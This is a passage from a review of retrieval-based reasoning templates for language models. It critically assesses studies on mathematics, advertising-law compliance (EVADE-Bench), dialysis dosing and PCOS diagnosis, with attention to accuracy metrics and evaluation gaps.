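Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux*, argue that similarity search over unstructured text works less well as a library grows. Their software instead searches for templates by name and tags. They used Gemini 2.0 to extract about 500 templates from solved mathematics problems. Each has a name, tags, a description, a scope (the kinds of problem it suits), a list of steps and examples. One template covers expressions containing √(R² − x²). Its method is to substitute x = R sin θ, which removes the square root.

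Hard problems often need more than one template, so the team trained a model to plan a sequence of them. Training favored sequences that led to more correct answers on a problem and similar ones. A second model carries out each step, and the planning model reviews the result and can change the rest of the sequence.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 56.7% of the problems, while its base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved 16.5%. The team also trained the model, so the templates alone did not produce this gain. QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model of the same size without the library, solved 50.0%.

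A separate test comes closer to isolating the effect of the templates. The team gave ordinary models a template with each problem, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 94.3%. However, the problems were variants of the examples stored with those templates, so every template fitted its problem. In a working library, retrieving the wrong template would also reduce accuracy.

*TemplateRL* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses templates mainly in training. The method starts from 500 problems and a fixed set of general actions, such as proposing the next sub-question. For each problem, a tree search tries many sequences of actions and scores them for correctness, with a penalty for length. The system keeps the best sequence as a template and discards the problem's content. During reinforcement learning, the model follows these templates as it generates practice solutions.

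With this guidance, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 33.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 16.7% after the same kind of reinforcement learning without templates. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is ten solved instead of five, which the paper reports as a 99% improvement. Across five mathematics tests, the average rose from 43.8% to 55.8%.

*TemplateRL* counts the conditions stated in a problem and chooses templates from problems with a similar count. This can work for general strategies, but it would not identify which protocol applies, because an iron case and an insulin case might state the same number of facts. Training on templates also makes corrections harder, because editing a template in the library does not change a model that has already learned from the faulty version.

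### Steps recombined inside the model's reasoning

Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-of-Thought*, store single steps instead of whole templates. They split about 3,340 mathematics templates into steps and linked each step to the next one in its template and to similar steps elsewhere. For a new problem, the software picks a starting step and then repeatedly adds the linked step with the highest score:

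score = similarity to the problem + 1 if the step comes next in the original template

The software stops after at most eight steps, or earlier if no good candidate remains. The bonus favors the original order, but the software can still join steps from different templates. It can also start in the middle of a template, because it chooses the starting step by giving a weight of 0.8 to similarity and 0.2 to being a first step. In a dosing template, that could skip a ferritin check at the beginning. Even if a specialist had approved every template, nobody would have approved the new combination.

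Ahmed and colleagues also tested placing the template inside the model's private reasoning, citing findings by Fu and colleagues and Li and colleagues that reasoning models often fail to follow instructions. The model then continues from the template as if it had written that text itself.

The main aim of putting the template in the model's reasoning was to save money and time. On four mathematics competitions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged about 44% accuracy this way and 46% with chain-of-thought prompting, but it wrote 8,000 tokens per problem instead of 11,000. The placement worked less well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-14B scored 57.7% without a template, 59.6% with one in the prompt and only 42.3% with one in its reasoning, where it wrote about half as much. The shorter reasoning may have left out work that these questions required.

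Larger models generally gained less from the method. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these models are less likely to follow an outside template because of their heavier reinforcement training, but did not test this explanation.

A newer method, *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), inserts complete worked examples into the reasoning. On a mathematics test, Qwen3-1.7B did better with this method than with ordinary reasoning or with retrieved examples in the prompt. Putting examples in the reasoning can therefore help a small model with mathematics, but the GPQA result is a reason to test it separately in any other field.

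### Revising templates after failures

Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *When Thoughts Meet Facts*, address the problem of bad templates that stay in the library. Their system, ToTAL, answers questions that require facts from several documents. The prompt contains all the templates along with the documents, and the model itself, rather than a separate selector, chooses which templates to combine.

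The system first tries the templates on training questions and scores each one by the answers it helped to produce. For each low-scoring template, a second language model reads the failed cases, explains what went wrong, and decides whether to keep the template, fix it, discard it or add a new one. One early template had two steps, which were to find the city where a company has its headquarters and then recall a famous building there. It failed on questions about markets and cultural sites, so the system broadened it to include them. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds of revision.

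Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 64.01 across four sets of questions with the revised templates, and 56.30 with the same documents and chain-of-thought prompting but no templates. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) continues in this direction with a method that stores a "when to use" field with each strategy and reviews the retrieved templates after every solved case.

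Experiments with agent skills, which are written instructions for AI agents, suggest that such testing and revision matter a lot. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested three agent setups on 87 tasks and found that human-curated skills raised their success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote in a separate session lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *Skill∞* (2026) improved skills automatically and reached 60.7% on the same benchmark, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills, 42.9% for self-written skills and 45.5% for no skills.

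These results partly support Yang and colleagues' preference for templates that have passed a check, since instructions that a model writes and uses without revision can be worse than none. They also suggest that a human doesn't have to write the instructions. But they measure task completion rather than compliance with domain rules.

### Why higher accuracy does not establish compliance

The developers of all the libraries described here built and tested them mainly to get more correct answers or use fewer tokens, mostly on mathematics and question answering. A mathematics test usually accepts any route to the right answer, so skipping an unnecessary template step doesn't lower a model's score.

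The ToTAL study's yes-or-no questions about housing law are the closest any of these experiments comes to rule-bound work. Templates raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on them from 75.00% to 82.67%. The gain is useful, but a model can answer "yes" correctly after overlooking an exception that happened not to matter. The score also does not separate misapplied rules from other errors, such as overlooking the relevant statute.

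Selecting templates by accuracy can preserve a dangerous one. In the earlier example of 1,000 dialysis patients, a template that omits the ferritin check could still score 98%, so a system like ToTAL would probably leave it unchanged. To catch the omission, the designer would have to score the patients with high ferritin separately or reject any template that breaks a hard rule even once.

### Whether the gains carry over to another model

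A developer may want to use a template tested with one model on another, and some evidence suggests this can work. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, Claude scored 70.94 on one question set with templates produced by Gemini and 70.11 with templates produced by GPT-4.1. It scored 63.87 with the documents alone and 73.30 with its own templates.

Templates worked less well when moved to a different subject. On a general question set, templates from the housing-law questions raised the score only from 17.32 to 18.29, while templates made for that set raised it to 30.08.

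*Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, a workshop paper by McConomy, Bond and colleagues published in September 2026, found much larger differences between models. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Grok and DeepSeek R1 the same library of 87 risk patterns and asked them to identify the risks in ten fictional uses of AI in real estate. Each pattern described the conditions that make a risk possible, how the harm would occur and the evidence for it. One pattern describes a model that disadvantages a protected group because its training data reflect past discrimination.

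The researchers compared four ways of using the library. In the simplest, the model picked and ranked ten patterns. The second added an instruction to think step by step. The third used a structured template with two stages. The model first shortlisted 15 patterns. It then marked every condition as present, partial or absent, with a quotation from the case, traced the possible harm and gave a score. In the fourth, the model played several roles that debated the choice. The team ran every combination of case, model and method three times, for 360 runs.

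The lead author, who has more than 20 years of experience in real estate, chose the five most relevant patterns for each case before seeing any output. The table shows the average percentage of those five that appeared in the model's top ten.

| Model | Library only | Step by step | Structured template | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 44 | 45 | 47 |
| Grok | 53 | 57 | 83 | 51 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55 | 47 | No usable output | 48 |

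The template raised Grok's score by 30 points but did not improve GPT-4o's, which fell slightly, though the decline was not statistically significant. DeepSeek R1 failed in all 30 of its structured runs because its long reasoning used up the available tokens before it produced the required output. A higher token limit might have fixed that, so the result is evidence of a practical incompatibility, not of an inability to do the analysis.

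Grok's gain probably came from the structure of the task. All four methods used the same patterns, and the step-by-step instruction added only four points. The structured method called the model twice and the simplest method called it once, but the debate method called it four times and brought no improvement.

The scores measure how many of the expert's choices a model found, and they do not penalize wrong additions. The expert reviewed 100 patterns from Grok's structured runs and judged 59 acceptable, 22 partly acceptable and 19 wrong. The judgments come from one person in one field, who helped design the method. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were already old when the paper appeared, so newer models may respond differently.

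McConomy and colleagues do not know why the models differed, but suggest that GPT-4o may already have reasoned in a similar way without the template. They recommend testing such a template on each model that will use it. A hospital following this advice would repeat the tests whenever it changed models, even if its templates stayed the same.

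## Dynamic Adjudication Templates tested on advertising rules

Yang and colleagues designed the Dynamic Adjudication Template for work governed by many written rules, so their experiments come closer to testing compliance than mathematics tests do. The model receives rules based on Chinese advertising law and decides which, if any, a product listing breaks.

### Disguised claims in product listings

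The listings come from EVADE-Bench, a collection of 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from Chinese shopping sites (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *EVADE*). They advertise products for weight loss, greater height, a better figure, or men's, women's or general health. Xu and Yang also lead the paper that introduced the templates, so one team produced both the method and the only benchmark used to test it.

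Sellers try to get past the platforms' checks by misspelling forbidden words, using slang and emojis, or blurring parts of an image. The rules include some examples of these disguises, such as "small fleshy lump" for a hemorrhoid and a single Chinese character for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*.

Each product category has its own rules, which take up about 600 to 3,400 tokens of the prompt. The model answers with one or more letters for the types of violation it finds, or with Z if it finds none. In the health-supplement category, a text that mentions kidney stones breaks the rule on stones only if it also contains a word for a treatment effect, such as "clear". A text is exempt and gets a Z if it cites an encyclopedia or a book, or if it is purely educational and names no product.

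Models often detect the suspicious content but apply the rules wrongly. Xu and colleagues classified 100 randomly chosen errors that GPT-4o made on images. In 46 of them, the model detected the relevant content but didn't find the rule that covered it. In another 33, it misinterpreted the rule.

People assigned the correct labels, with some influence from models. After a first round of labeling, the team compared the annotators' labels with the answers of o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max. Professional annotators then reviewed the cases that differed, using the models' answers as a reference. This can catch mistakes by tired annotators, but it may also have moved some labels toward the answers of models the team later tested. Agreement among the experts was between 0.67 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

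### Partial and full accuracy

A listing can break several rules at once, so the correct answer is a set of labels. If Cᵢ is the set the model gives for listing i and Gᵢ is the correct set, the benchmark's two scores are

full accuracy = share of listings for which Cᵢ = Gᵢ

partial accuracy = share of listings for which Cᵢ and Gᵢ have at least one label in common

One image in the benchmark advertises "easy slimming" and a loss of 15 kilograms in a month. The correct labels are C and D, but the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered only D. This answer counts as correct under partial accuracy but wrong under full accuracy.

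Partial accuracy is very lenient, since a model that listed every label for every product would score 100%. Some weaker models give contradictory answers, marking a listing both as a violation and as Z, and partial accuracy counts such an answer as correct if either part is right. Yang and colleagues report partial accuracy in the main text and full accuracy in an appendix.

On the texts, people scored 69.34% for partial accuracy and 57.03% for full accuracy. The best language model scores that Xu and colleagues found were 54.64% for partial accuracy, by DeepSeek-R1, and 31.59% for full accuracy, by GPT-4.1. The low human scores suggest that many cases are open to dispute, so some of the models' apparent errors may be too.

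More free-form reasoning did little to close the gap. Xu and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. Turning it on changed partial accuracy by −0.85 to +0.81 percentage points and full accuracy by −1.45 to +1.20 points.

### How the team built its library

Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules for a category and wrote ten seed templates. The prompt required each one to differ from the others in its logic, its division into steps or its point of view. To expand the set, the team gave the model the opening steps of each seed and asked for new endings, then had the resulting templates rewritten in several styles. The team used another prompt to replace general words such as "disease" and "product" with slots.

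To pre-validate the templates, the team ran each one on a random 20% sample of the data with the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept those that scored above a threshold. Some categories had few texts in the sample. Body-shaping had only about 40, so a template that is right half the time could easily score 42% or 58% by chance.

The final scores seem to come from the other 80% of the texts. Every body-shaping percentage in the main results corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 162, the number left after removing a fifth of the category's 202. The other categories fit the same pattern. This counts in the study's favor, because it means the team did not score the templates on the texts it had used to choose them.

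### Three stages in one prompt

Once a template is chosen, the model works in three stages. It first reads the whole listing, ignoring the details, and forms an initial judgment. It then extracts the evidence for each slot in the template and compares it with the rules. In the last stage, adjudication, it decides whether the evidence confirms the initial judgment or leads to a different one.

The paper illustrates this with a listing that contains the phrase "grow taller". Claims about increasing height normally break the rules, but products aimed at minors are exempt. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model matched the phrase to the rule, overlooked the exemption and reported a violation. With the template, it also checked for exemptions, found that this one applied and answered Z. Free-form reasoning can stop at the first match, so a fixed step for checking exemptions is a sensible remedy.

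In an example from Xu and colleagues, an advertisement presents four cans of children's milk powder as the solution for a child who is not tall enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet quoted the exemption for minors and answered Z, but the benchmark's label is A, a claim about height. Another condition may override the exemption here, or the label may be wrong. If the label is wrong, a template would lose points for applying the exemption correctly.

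The method's pseudocode has separate functions for extraction, matching and adjudication, but under the published prompt the model does all three in one response. No outside program checks the evidence or the comparison with the rules. The prompt includes the instruction to "operate like a precise rule engine", which the model can fail to follow.

The wording of the evidence stage may also work against its purpose. The prompt has the model analyze the slots "to try and substantiate the conclusion from your holistic analysis". A model that has wrongly classified "grow taller" as a violation might therefore look mainly for supporting evidence. The model can revise its conclusion in the last stage, but the experiments do not measure how often it did so.

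In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, the initial judgment alone led to the same failures as ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Models that gathered evidence without a final adjudication often focused too much on particular words and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### How the selector chooses a template

For each listing, the selector combines two scores for every template in the library. The global score is the template's accuracy on the 20% sample. The local score, produced by a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for this purpose, estimates how well the template suits the listing.

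Each training pair contained two templates tried on the same listing, one that led to a correct answer and one that led to a wrong answer. The team used direct preference optimization, which makes a model assign a higher probability to the preferred item in each pair. It sampled 12,000 pairs per category. For body shaping, the 12,000 pairs would all have come from 40 or so texts, about 300 pairs per text.

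The selector rescales both scores so that the worst template in the library gets 0 and the best gets 1, a step known as min-max normalization:

normalized score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

final score = λ × normalized global score + (1 − λ) × normalized local score

The weight λ ranges from 0, where only a template's fit to the current listing counts, to 1, where only its general record counts. The following made-up example has three templates, and higher scores are better.

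| Template | Global score | Local score | Normalized global | Normalized local | Final score at λ = 0.7 | Final score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

At λ = 0.7, the selector chooses template B, which has the best general record. At λ = 0.3, it chooses C, which suits this listing best. The choice changes at about λ = 0.59.

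Because of the normalization, adding or removing any template can change how the system handles existing cases, even if nobody has edited the checked templates involved. Suppose a developer adds a template D with a global score of 0.30 and a local score of 0.2. D is worse than the others and will not be chosen, but it widens the range of global scores, so C's normalized global score rises from 0.5 to 0.83 while B's remains 1. At λ = 0.7, C's final score becomes 0.88 and B's is still 0.79, so the selector switches from B to C.

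The paper's formula for the local score also contains a sign error. The text explains that a template to which the model assigns a higher probability should get a higher score. The printed formula is

local score = −(1/m) × Σ log P(token)

where m is the number of tokens in the template. This is the average negative log-likelihood, which gets smaller as the probabilities rise. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the formula gives 0.69, and if every token has a probability of 0.25, it gives 1.39. The less probable template would win, so the minus sign has to go. The mistake is probably only in the paper and not in the software, because selection by local score alone gave better results than random selection.

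### Results on texts and images

The paper's main result is that Qwen-2.5-7B's overall partial accuracy rose from 34.11% with chain-of-thought prompting to 62.49% with the templates. These figures do not match the category scores in the same table, which average 37.5% and 63.8%. Weighting each category by its number of texts, as Xu and colleagues do for their overall scores, gives averages of 39.0% and 58.7%. The improvement is then still large, but about 20 percentage points instead of 28.

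The other four small models also improved, by 11 to 22 points on the paper's overall measure. The team had filtered the templates using Qwen2.5-7B alone, so the templates evidently carried over to other models, although Qwen2.5-7B gained the most.

Full accuracy better measures whether a model identified all the violations and no others. Qwen-2.5-7B's full accuracy rose by 51.9 points on body-shaping products but only 5.4 points on weight-loss products. The table gives four other models' full accuracy, in percent, with chain-of-thought prompting and then with templates.

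| Category | InternLM3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body shaping | 30.2 → 56.2 | 38.9 → 54.3 | 46.9 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 79.6 |
| Women's health | 20.7 → 59.8 | 47.3 → 60.9 | 56.2 → 71.0 | 41.4 → 58.0 |
| Height growth | 26.6 → 51.2 | 28.2 → 39.0 | 23.0 → 36.3 | 16.9 → 21.2 |
| Men's health | 45.2 → 57.1 | 36.8 → 55.9 | 42.2 → 50.6 | 37.7 → 54.4 |
| Weight loss | 9.6 → 17.0 | 20.9 → 26.8 | 24.9 → 24.9 | 26.6 → 22.9 |
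| Health supplements | 23.3 → 33.9 | 19.7 → 28.4 | 18.4 → 25.8 | 18.1 → 17.3 |
| All, weighted by number of texts | 27 → 43 | 29 → 41 | 31 → 39 | 29 → 35 |

Even with templates, all four models remained well below the human score of 57%. On weight-loss products, their answers were at least partly wrong for roughly three-quarters or more of the texts.

Partial accuracy on texts rose for all nine models in all six categories. Full accuracy fell in only three cases: by 3.7 points for DeepSeek-R1 on weight loss, by 0.8 for the same model on health supplements, and by 0.3 for ChatGLM4-9B on weight loss. DeepSeek-R1's partial accuracy on weight loss rose by 8.8 points. The model may have begun to list more labels per text, which makes it easier to include a correct one but harder to match the set exactly.

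Small models with templates lose most of their advantage over much larger models when the larger models get templates too. Yang and colleagues emphasize that the small models can match or beat the larger ones, but in their main table only the small models have templates. In the appendix, where both have them, Qwen-2.5-7B has an average partial accuracy of 63.8% over the six categories, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4.1 and 68.2% for DeepSeek-R1. The small model also depends on a selector with twice as many parameters.

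One passage in the paper says the small model "surpassed" DeepSeek-R1 on body shaping, but gives scores of 62.35 for the small model and 69.14 for DeepSeek-R1. The table lists 77.78 and 74.69, so the small model did score higher in that category, but the numbers in the text are wrong.

Templates helped the larger models less, raising average partial accuracy by about 8 points for GPT-4.1 and about 7 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 26 for Qwen-2.5-7B. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiments do not show how much current models would benefit.

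The team tested Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and Qwen-VL-Max on images. GPT-4o's partial accuracy on body-shaping products rose from 67.3% to 82.4%, and its full accuracy from 29.5% to 40.0%. On women's health products, GPT-4o's partial accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Full accuracy also fell slightly for Claude on health supplements and for Qwen-VL-Max on women's health products. Smaller vision models benefited less, and the team suspects these models do not understand or follow the templates well enough.

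### What the template and the selector each contribute

The ablations with Qwen-2.5-7B help explain where the improvement came from. The table gives partial accuracy in percent, and the last column is the unweighted average of the six categories.

| Method | Body | Women | Height | Men | Weight | Health | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.69 | 37.87 | 41.08 | 53.83 | 38.14 | 29.56 | 37.5 |
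| Random template | 37.65 | 57.40 | 49.89 | 57.28 | 44.92 | 31.99 | 46.5 |
| Global score only (λ = 1) | 39.51 | 68.64 | 58.69 | 59.59 | 51.69 | 33.12 | 51.9 |
| Local score only (λ = 0) | 58.02 | 59.17 | 59.59 | 62.45 | 44.92 | 30.05 | 52.4 |
| Both, λ = 0.3 | 49.38 | 60.45 | 60.04 | 61.69 | 53.67 | 35.86 | 53.5 |
| Both, λ = 0.7 | 77.78 | 78.11 | 61.40 | 62.84 | 61.30 | 41.36 | 63.8 |

A randomly chosen template raised the average by 9 points, about a third of the full 26-point gain, so having some structure to follow helps even when the template isn't matched to the listing. The rest of the gain depended on the selector.

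With the global score alone (λ = 1), the selector ignores the listing and always uses the template with the best record. This gave more than half of the full gain. A lawyer could review one template per product category much more easily than a large library, and the developer would not need to train a selector.

The results for different values of λ are strangely uneven. On body-shaping products, accuracy fell from 58% to 49% as λ rose from 0 to 0.3, then jumped to 78% at 0.7 and dropped to 40% at 1. With 162 texts, chance alone would usually move a score by only about 4 points. Yang and colleagues say λ = 0.7 worked well because the two scores have complementary strengths, but this does not explain why mixing them at λ = 0.3 did worse than using the local score alone.

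The paper is also unclear about which data the team used to choose λ, describing the value as "empirically tuned on representative settings". Its published comparison uses the test texts, and the scores for λ = 0.7 are the same as the main results. If the team picked the value after seeing those scores, the results are somewhat too favorable. A developer who copied the method would need to choose λ on separate data and might see a smaller advantage.

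Another ablation varied the number of templates available to the selector. With five, the average was 46.5%, no better than choosing at random from the library. It rose to 54.0% with ten and 63.8% with all of them. The row for zero templates is probably a copying error. It is identical to the row for the local score alone in the other ablation, but a system without templates should score about the same as chain-of-thought prompting.

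### What the experiments establish about pre-validated templates

Gemini wrote the templates in Yang and colleagues' library, so the library's claimed advantage over using model-generated templates directly must come from the accuracy filter and the selector. The experiments do not test this advantage. They compare the library with chain-of-thought prompting, which uses no template, rather than with a model that writes a new template for each listing and uses it unchecked, much as earlier structured methods did. They also do not test the templates that failed the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter improved the results. Choosing at random among the templates that passed still left average partial accuracy below 50%.

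The paper's references do not fill this gap. It supports its warning with the hallucination survey mentioned earlier, and for its repository it cites the 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant documents. Neither is an experiment on unchecked reasoning templates.

The templates also had a data advantage over chain-of-thought prompting. The team used correct labels for a fifth of the listings to filter the templates and train the selector, while the chain-of-thought method used none. Xu and colleagues used the same share of labeled texts more simply. For each new text, their software retrieved the most similar labeled text and added it to the prompt, which also improved accuracy. A direct comparison would show whether the labels improve accuracy more when used for templates or for retrieved examples.

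The scores also fall far short of the promised compliance. A partial accuracy of 62.49% means that more than a third of the answers contained no correct label. Some answers counted as correct still missed a violation or added a false one.

Neither accuracy score separates missed violations from false reports, the two mistakes that matter most to a platform. A missed violation may lead to a fine for the platform, and a false report may cause a seller to lose a lawful listing. More usefully, the team could have used the labels in EVADE-Bench to report how many violating listings the model marked as Z and how many exempt listings it marked as violations. The second figure would directly test the benefit suggested by the "grow taller" example.

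The claim of determinism has even less support. The selector should choose the same template for the same listing as long as the library and the scores stay the same. But the model then writes its analysis freely, so the final answer can still change from one run to the next. Xu and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the choice of tokens partly random and so permits this variation. Yang and colleagues give a single score for each setting and do not report how often repeated runs agreed.

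Yang and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026. No other team is known to have repeated the experiment.

Rewriting the rules may bring some of the same benefit with less effort. In a second version of the benchmark, Xu and colleagues put the rules for all six categories into one prompt and merged those that overlapped. The prompt grew to about 7,000 tokens and the number of labels to 26, which should have made the task harder. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's partial accuracy rose from 38.48% to 53.18% and its full accuracy from 27.18% to 50.60%, without any template. Part of this gain probably came from merging, which made the question easier because a model can't confuse two rules that have become one. The gain also suggests that unclear boundaries between the rules caused many of the original errors. Yang and colleagues did not report a test of their templates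 with the merged rules, so it is unknown how much the templates would add to clearer rules.

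## Templates written for a single clinical protocol or legal test

Yang and colleagues needed a selector because they had many templates for each product category. A hospital that wants help with one dosing protocol needs only one template. Its specialists can write the protocol's exact thresholds into that template and read it in full before the clinic uses it. The model then follows the same steps for every patient.

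### A dosing template in full

The iron rule in the earlier examples comes from AnemiaCare HD, a system that Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues built at the Mayo Clinic and described in December 2025. It advises on iron and an erythropoiesis-stimulating agent (ESA), a drug that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Dialysis clinics adjust both based on blood tests, including levels of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in those cells. Changing the ESA dose too often can make hemoglobin swing above and below its target. The team describes the underlying model only as "GPT-based".

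The template requires six values in a fixed order, and all but the direction of the trend have a permitted range.

| Input | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Hemoglobin | 5 to 15 g/dL |
| Rate of change in hemoglobin | −2.0 to +2.0 g/dL per week |
| Direction of the trend | Increasing or decreasing |
| Transferrin saturation | 0 to 60% |
| Ferritin | 50 to 2,000 ng/mL |
| Current weekly ESA dose | 0 to 200 micrograms |

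If a value is missing, out of range or inconsistent with another value, the system gives no dose and asks for clarification or a clinician's review. This would catch a ferritin of 1,350 mistyped as 13,500, but not one mistyped as 135, which is a plausible value for another patient.

The answer has a fixed form too, with fields for the ESA, the iron, the timing and safety notes. For each clinical finding, the model may recommend only a few actions, such as "hold ESA" or "discontinue iron". If the model generates anything else, or a dose the protocol doesn't support, the system is supposed to show a standard message requesting clinician review. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues do not describe a separate program that enforces these limits, and they write that the model itself checks the inputs. Some of the safeguards may therefore be instructions in the prompt, which a model can fail to follow.

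In the worked example, a patient has a hemoglobin of 8.7 g/dL that is falling by 0.3 a week, a transferrin saturation of 18%, a ferritin of 150 and an ESA dose of 40 micrograms a week. All the values are in range, so the system can apply the rules.

| Facts | Rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin 8.7, falling by 0.3 a week | Below 9.0 and falling gradually: raise the ESA by 10 micrograms | Raise the weekly dose from 40 to 50 micrograms |
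| Saturation 18%, ferritin 150 | Saturation below 20% and ferritin below 200: give a loading course of iron | Give 200 mg at each of five treatments |

Under the safety note, the clinic should watch for a rapid drop in hemoglobin and measure ferritin again after the course. A small change in the facts can change the answer. If hemoglobin were falling by 0.6 a week, the system would have to notify the clinician, because the protocol's limit for a gradual fall is 0.5.

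The rule that the ESA dose may change only once every two weeks is hard to apply because the six input values do not include the date of the last change. The system can instruct the clinic to wait two weeks before the next change, but it cannot determine from the inputs alone whether the clinic has already changed the dose within the past two weeks.

The team tested a loosely worded prompt on 300 simulated cases and the full template on another 300. Two kidney specialists judged the answers without being told which prompt had produced them, although the template's format may have revealed it. A dose that differed from the protocol's counted as a deviation even if it was reasonable.

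With the loose prompt, 96 of 300 answers (32%) followed the protocol. The most common error was changing the ESA dose incorrectly. In several cases the model continued the ESA when hemoglobin was above 12.5, where the protocol requires clinicians to hold it, or suggested iron when ferritin was above 1,200. With the template, all 300 answers followed the protocol.

### Rules and structure added at the same time

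The improvement is very large, but the team changed several things between the two tests. It added detailed ESA rules, a complete iron algorithm, timing limits, safety checks, required inputs and a fixed output format, so the loose prompt probably contained few of the protocol's exact rules. The table shows the two combinations the study compared and the two it left out.

| | Free-form reasoning | Template and checks |
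|---|---|---|
| Loose prompt without the full rules | 96 of 300 | Not tested |
| Full rules in the prompt | Not tested | 300 of 300 |

Some of the failures with the loose prompt may have come from missing rules rather than poor reasoning, because a model can't follow a local protocol it hasn't been given.

A test that gives the model the full rules but lets it reason freely is missing. If a model followed the protocol in 95% of cases in that test, the template and checks would account for only the last 5 percentage points. In the neuroradiology study by Bazerbachi and colleagues, attaching the guideline text greatly improved compliance without any template, which suggests that supplying the rules matters a great deal.

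The test cases also favored the system. The team built them from the protocol's own categories, such as ferritin from 801 to 1,200, so they covered the important thresholds. But each case consisted of six clean numbers, and the test involved no real patients. In a clinic, a person or program would first have to find those numbers in a record that might contain several conflicting results. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues caution that the findings are not evidence of better clinical decisions or outcomes.

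Every answer in the template test contained a structured recommendation, so the default message seems never to have replaced one. The study therefore does not show that the system abstains when it should, which matters because the published rules give no action for some combinations of values. The 300 successes also cannot rule out rare failures.

### Diagnosis one criterion at a time

*Mapis* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effect of fixed steps from the effect of the rules. It describes a system for diagnosing polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a common hormonal disorder. Doctors diagnose PCOS if a patient has at least two of three features: irregular menstrual cycles, an excess of androgens (hormones such as testosterone) and polycystic ovaries on ultrasound. They must also rule out other causes, such as thyroid disease.

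Mapis divides this procedure among several prompts. The model first assesses the patient's cycles and visible signs of excess androgens, such as body hair. If these are inconclusive, it examines the hormone tests and then, if necessary, the ultrasound findings. If the patient meets two criteria, a separate step checks for other causes. Each prompt gives the model a role, the relevant thresholds, one task and a form to complete. For each criterion, the model must write "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" and give a reason.

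The team tested Mapis on the records of 170 patients at a Shenzhen hospital who had either PCOS or another ovulation disorder that can resemble it. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with different methods.

| Method | Correct diagnoses (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 81.76 |
| Free-form reasoning | 84.71 |
| One prompt with retrieved guideline text | 85.12 |
| Mapis with one combined assessment | 85.29 |
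| Mapis without the step for other causes | 86.47 |
| Full Mapis | 91.76 |

The most informative comparison replaced Mapis's separate steps with a single combined assessment but kept its store of guideline knowledge. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points, or 11 patients. This is better evidence for fixed steps than the dialysis study provides, but 11 patients at one hospital is a small number, and some of the gain may have come from extra computation. Mapis used about twice as many tokens as the single-prompt methods and took four times as long.

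On a public dataset from India, free-form reasoning lowered the accuracy of all four models tested. GPT-4o's detection rate for PCOS fell from 56% with a direct answer to 14% with step-by-step reasoning. But on the Shenzhen data, free-form reasoning improved three of the four models. Mapis also had a much smaller advantage on the Indian data, where it scored 89.91% and the best conventional machine-learning method scored 88.99%, a difference of one patient in a test set of about 109.

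He and colleagues describe one of the Shenzhen false positives as a "rigidity trap", in which Mapis applied the guideline too mechanically. It treated the patient's mild acne and body-hair score of 1 as definite evidence of excess androgens, even though her testosterone was normal. They argue that a human expert would have dismissed such weak signs.

The published prompt suggests a different explanation. It sets the threshold for the body-hair score at 2 and describes acne as weak evidence on its own. A model that applied those rules strictly would not have counted this patient's signs as definite. The model seems to have departed from the template rather than followed it too strictly, and a simple numerical check on the score might have prevented the error.

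### General procedures for medical questions

Some medical templates prescribe a way of reasoning rather than a particular protocol. They contain no local thresholds, so tests of them measure accuracy more than compliance.

*MedCoT-RAG* (Wang, Khatibi and Rahmani, 2025) had Llama 3 8B answer medical exam questions in four steps. The model identified the clinical features, explained what could cause them, compared possible diagnoses and combined the evidence into an answer. It scored 70.1% on a set of U.S. licensing questions, compared with 57.8% using ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 60.6% using ordinary reasoning with retrieved medical documents.

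The full system's 9.5-point gain over the last method cannot be credited to the four steps alone, because Wang and colleagues also changed how the software chose documents, giving extra weight to texts with causal phrases such as "leads to". They did not test either change without the other, so either could account for most of the gain.

Kopka and Feufel (2026) used procedures from psychology in a larger experiment, *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*. They gave ten ChatGPT models 45 symptom descriptions that patients had posted online. The models had to recommend emergency care, a non-urgent visit to a doctor or self-care. Two physicians had agreed on the correct answer for each case.

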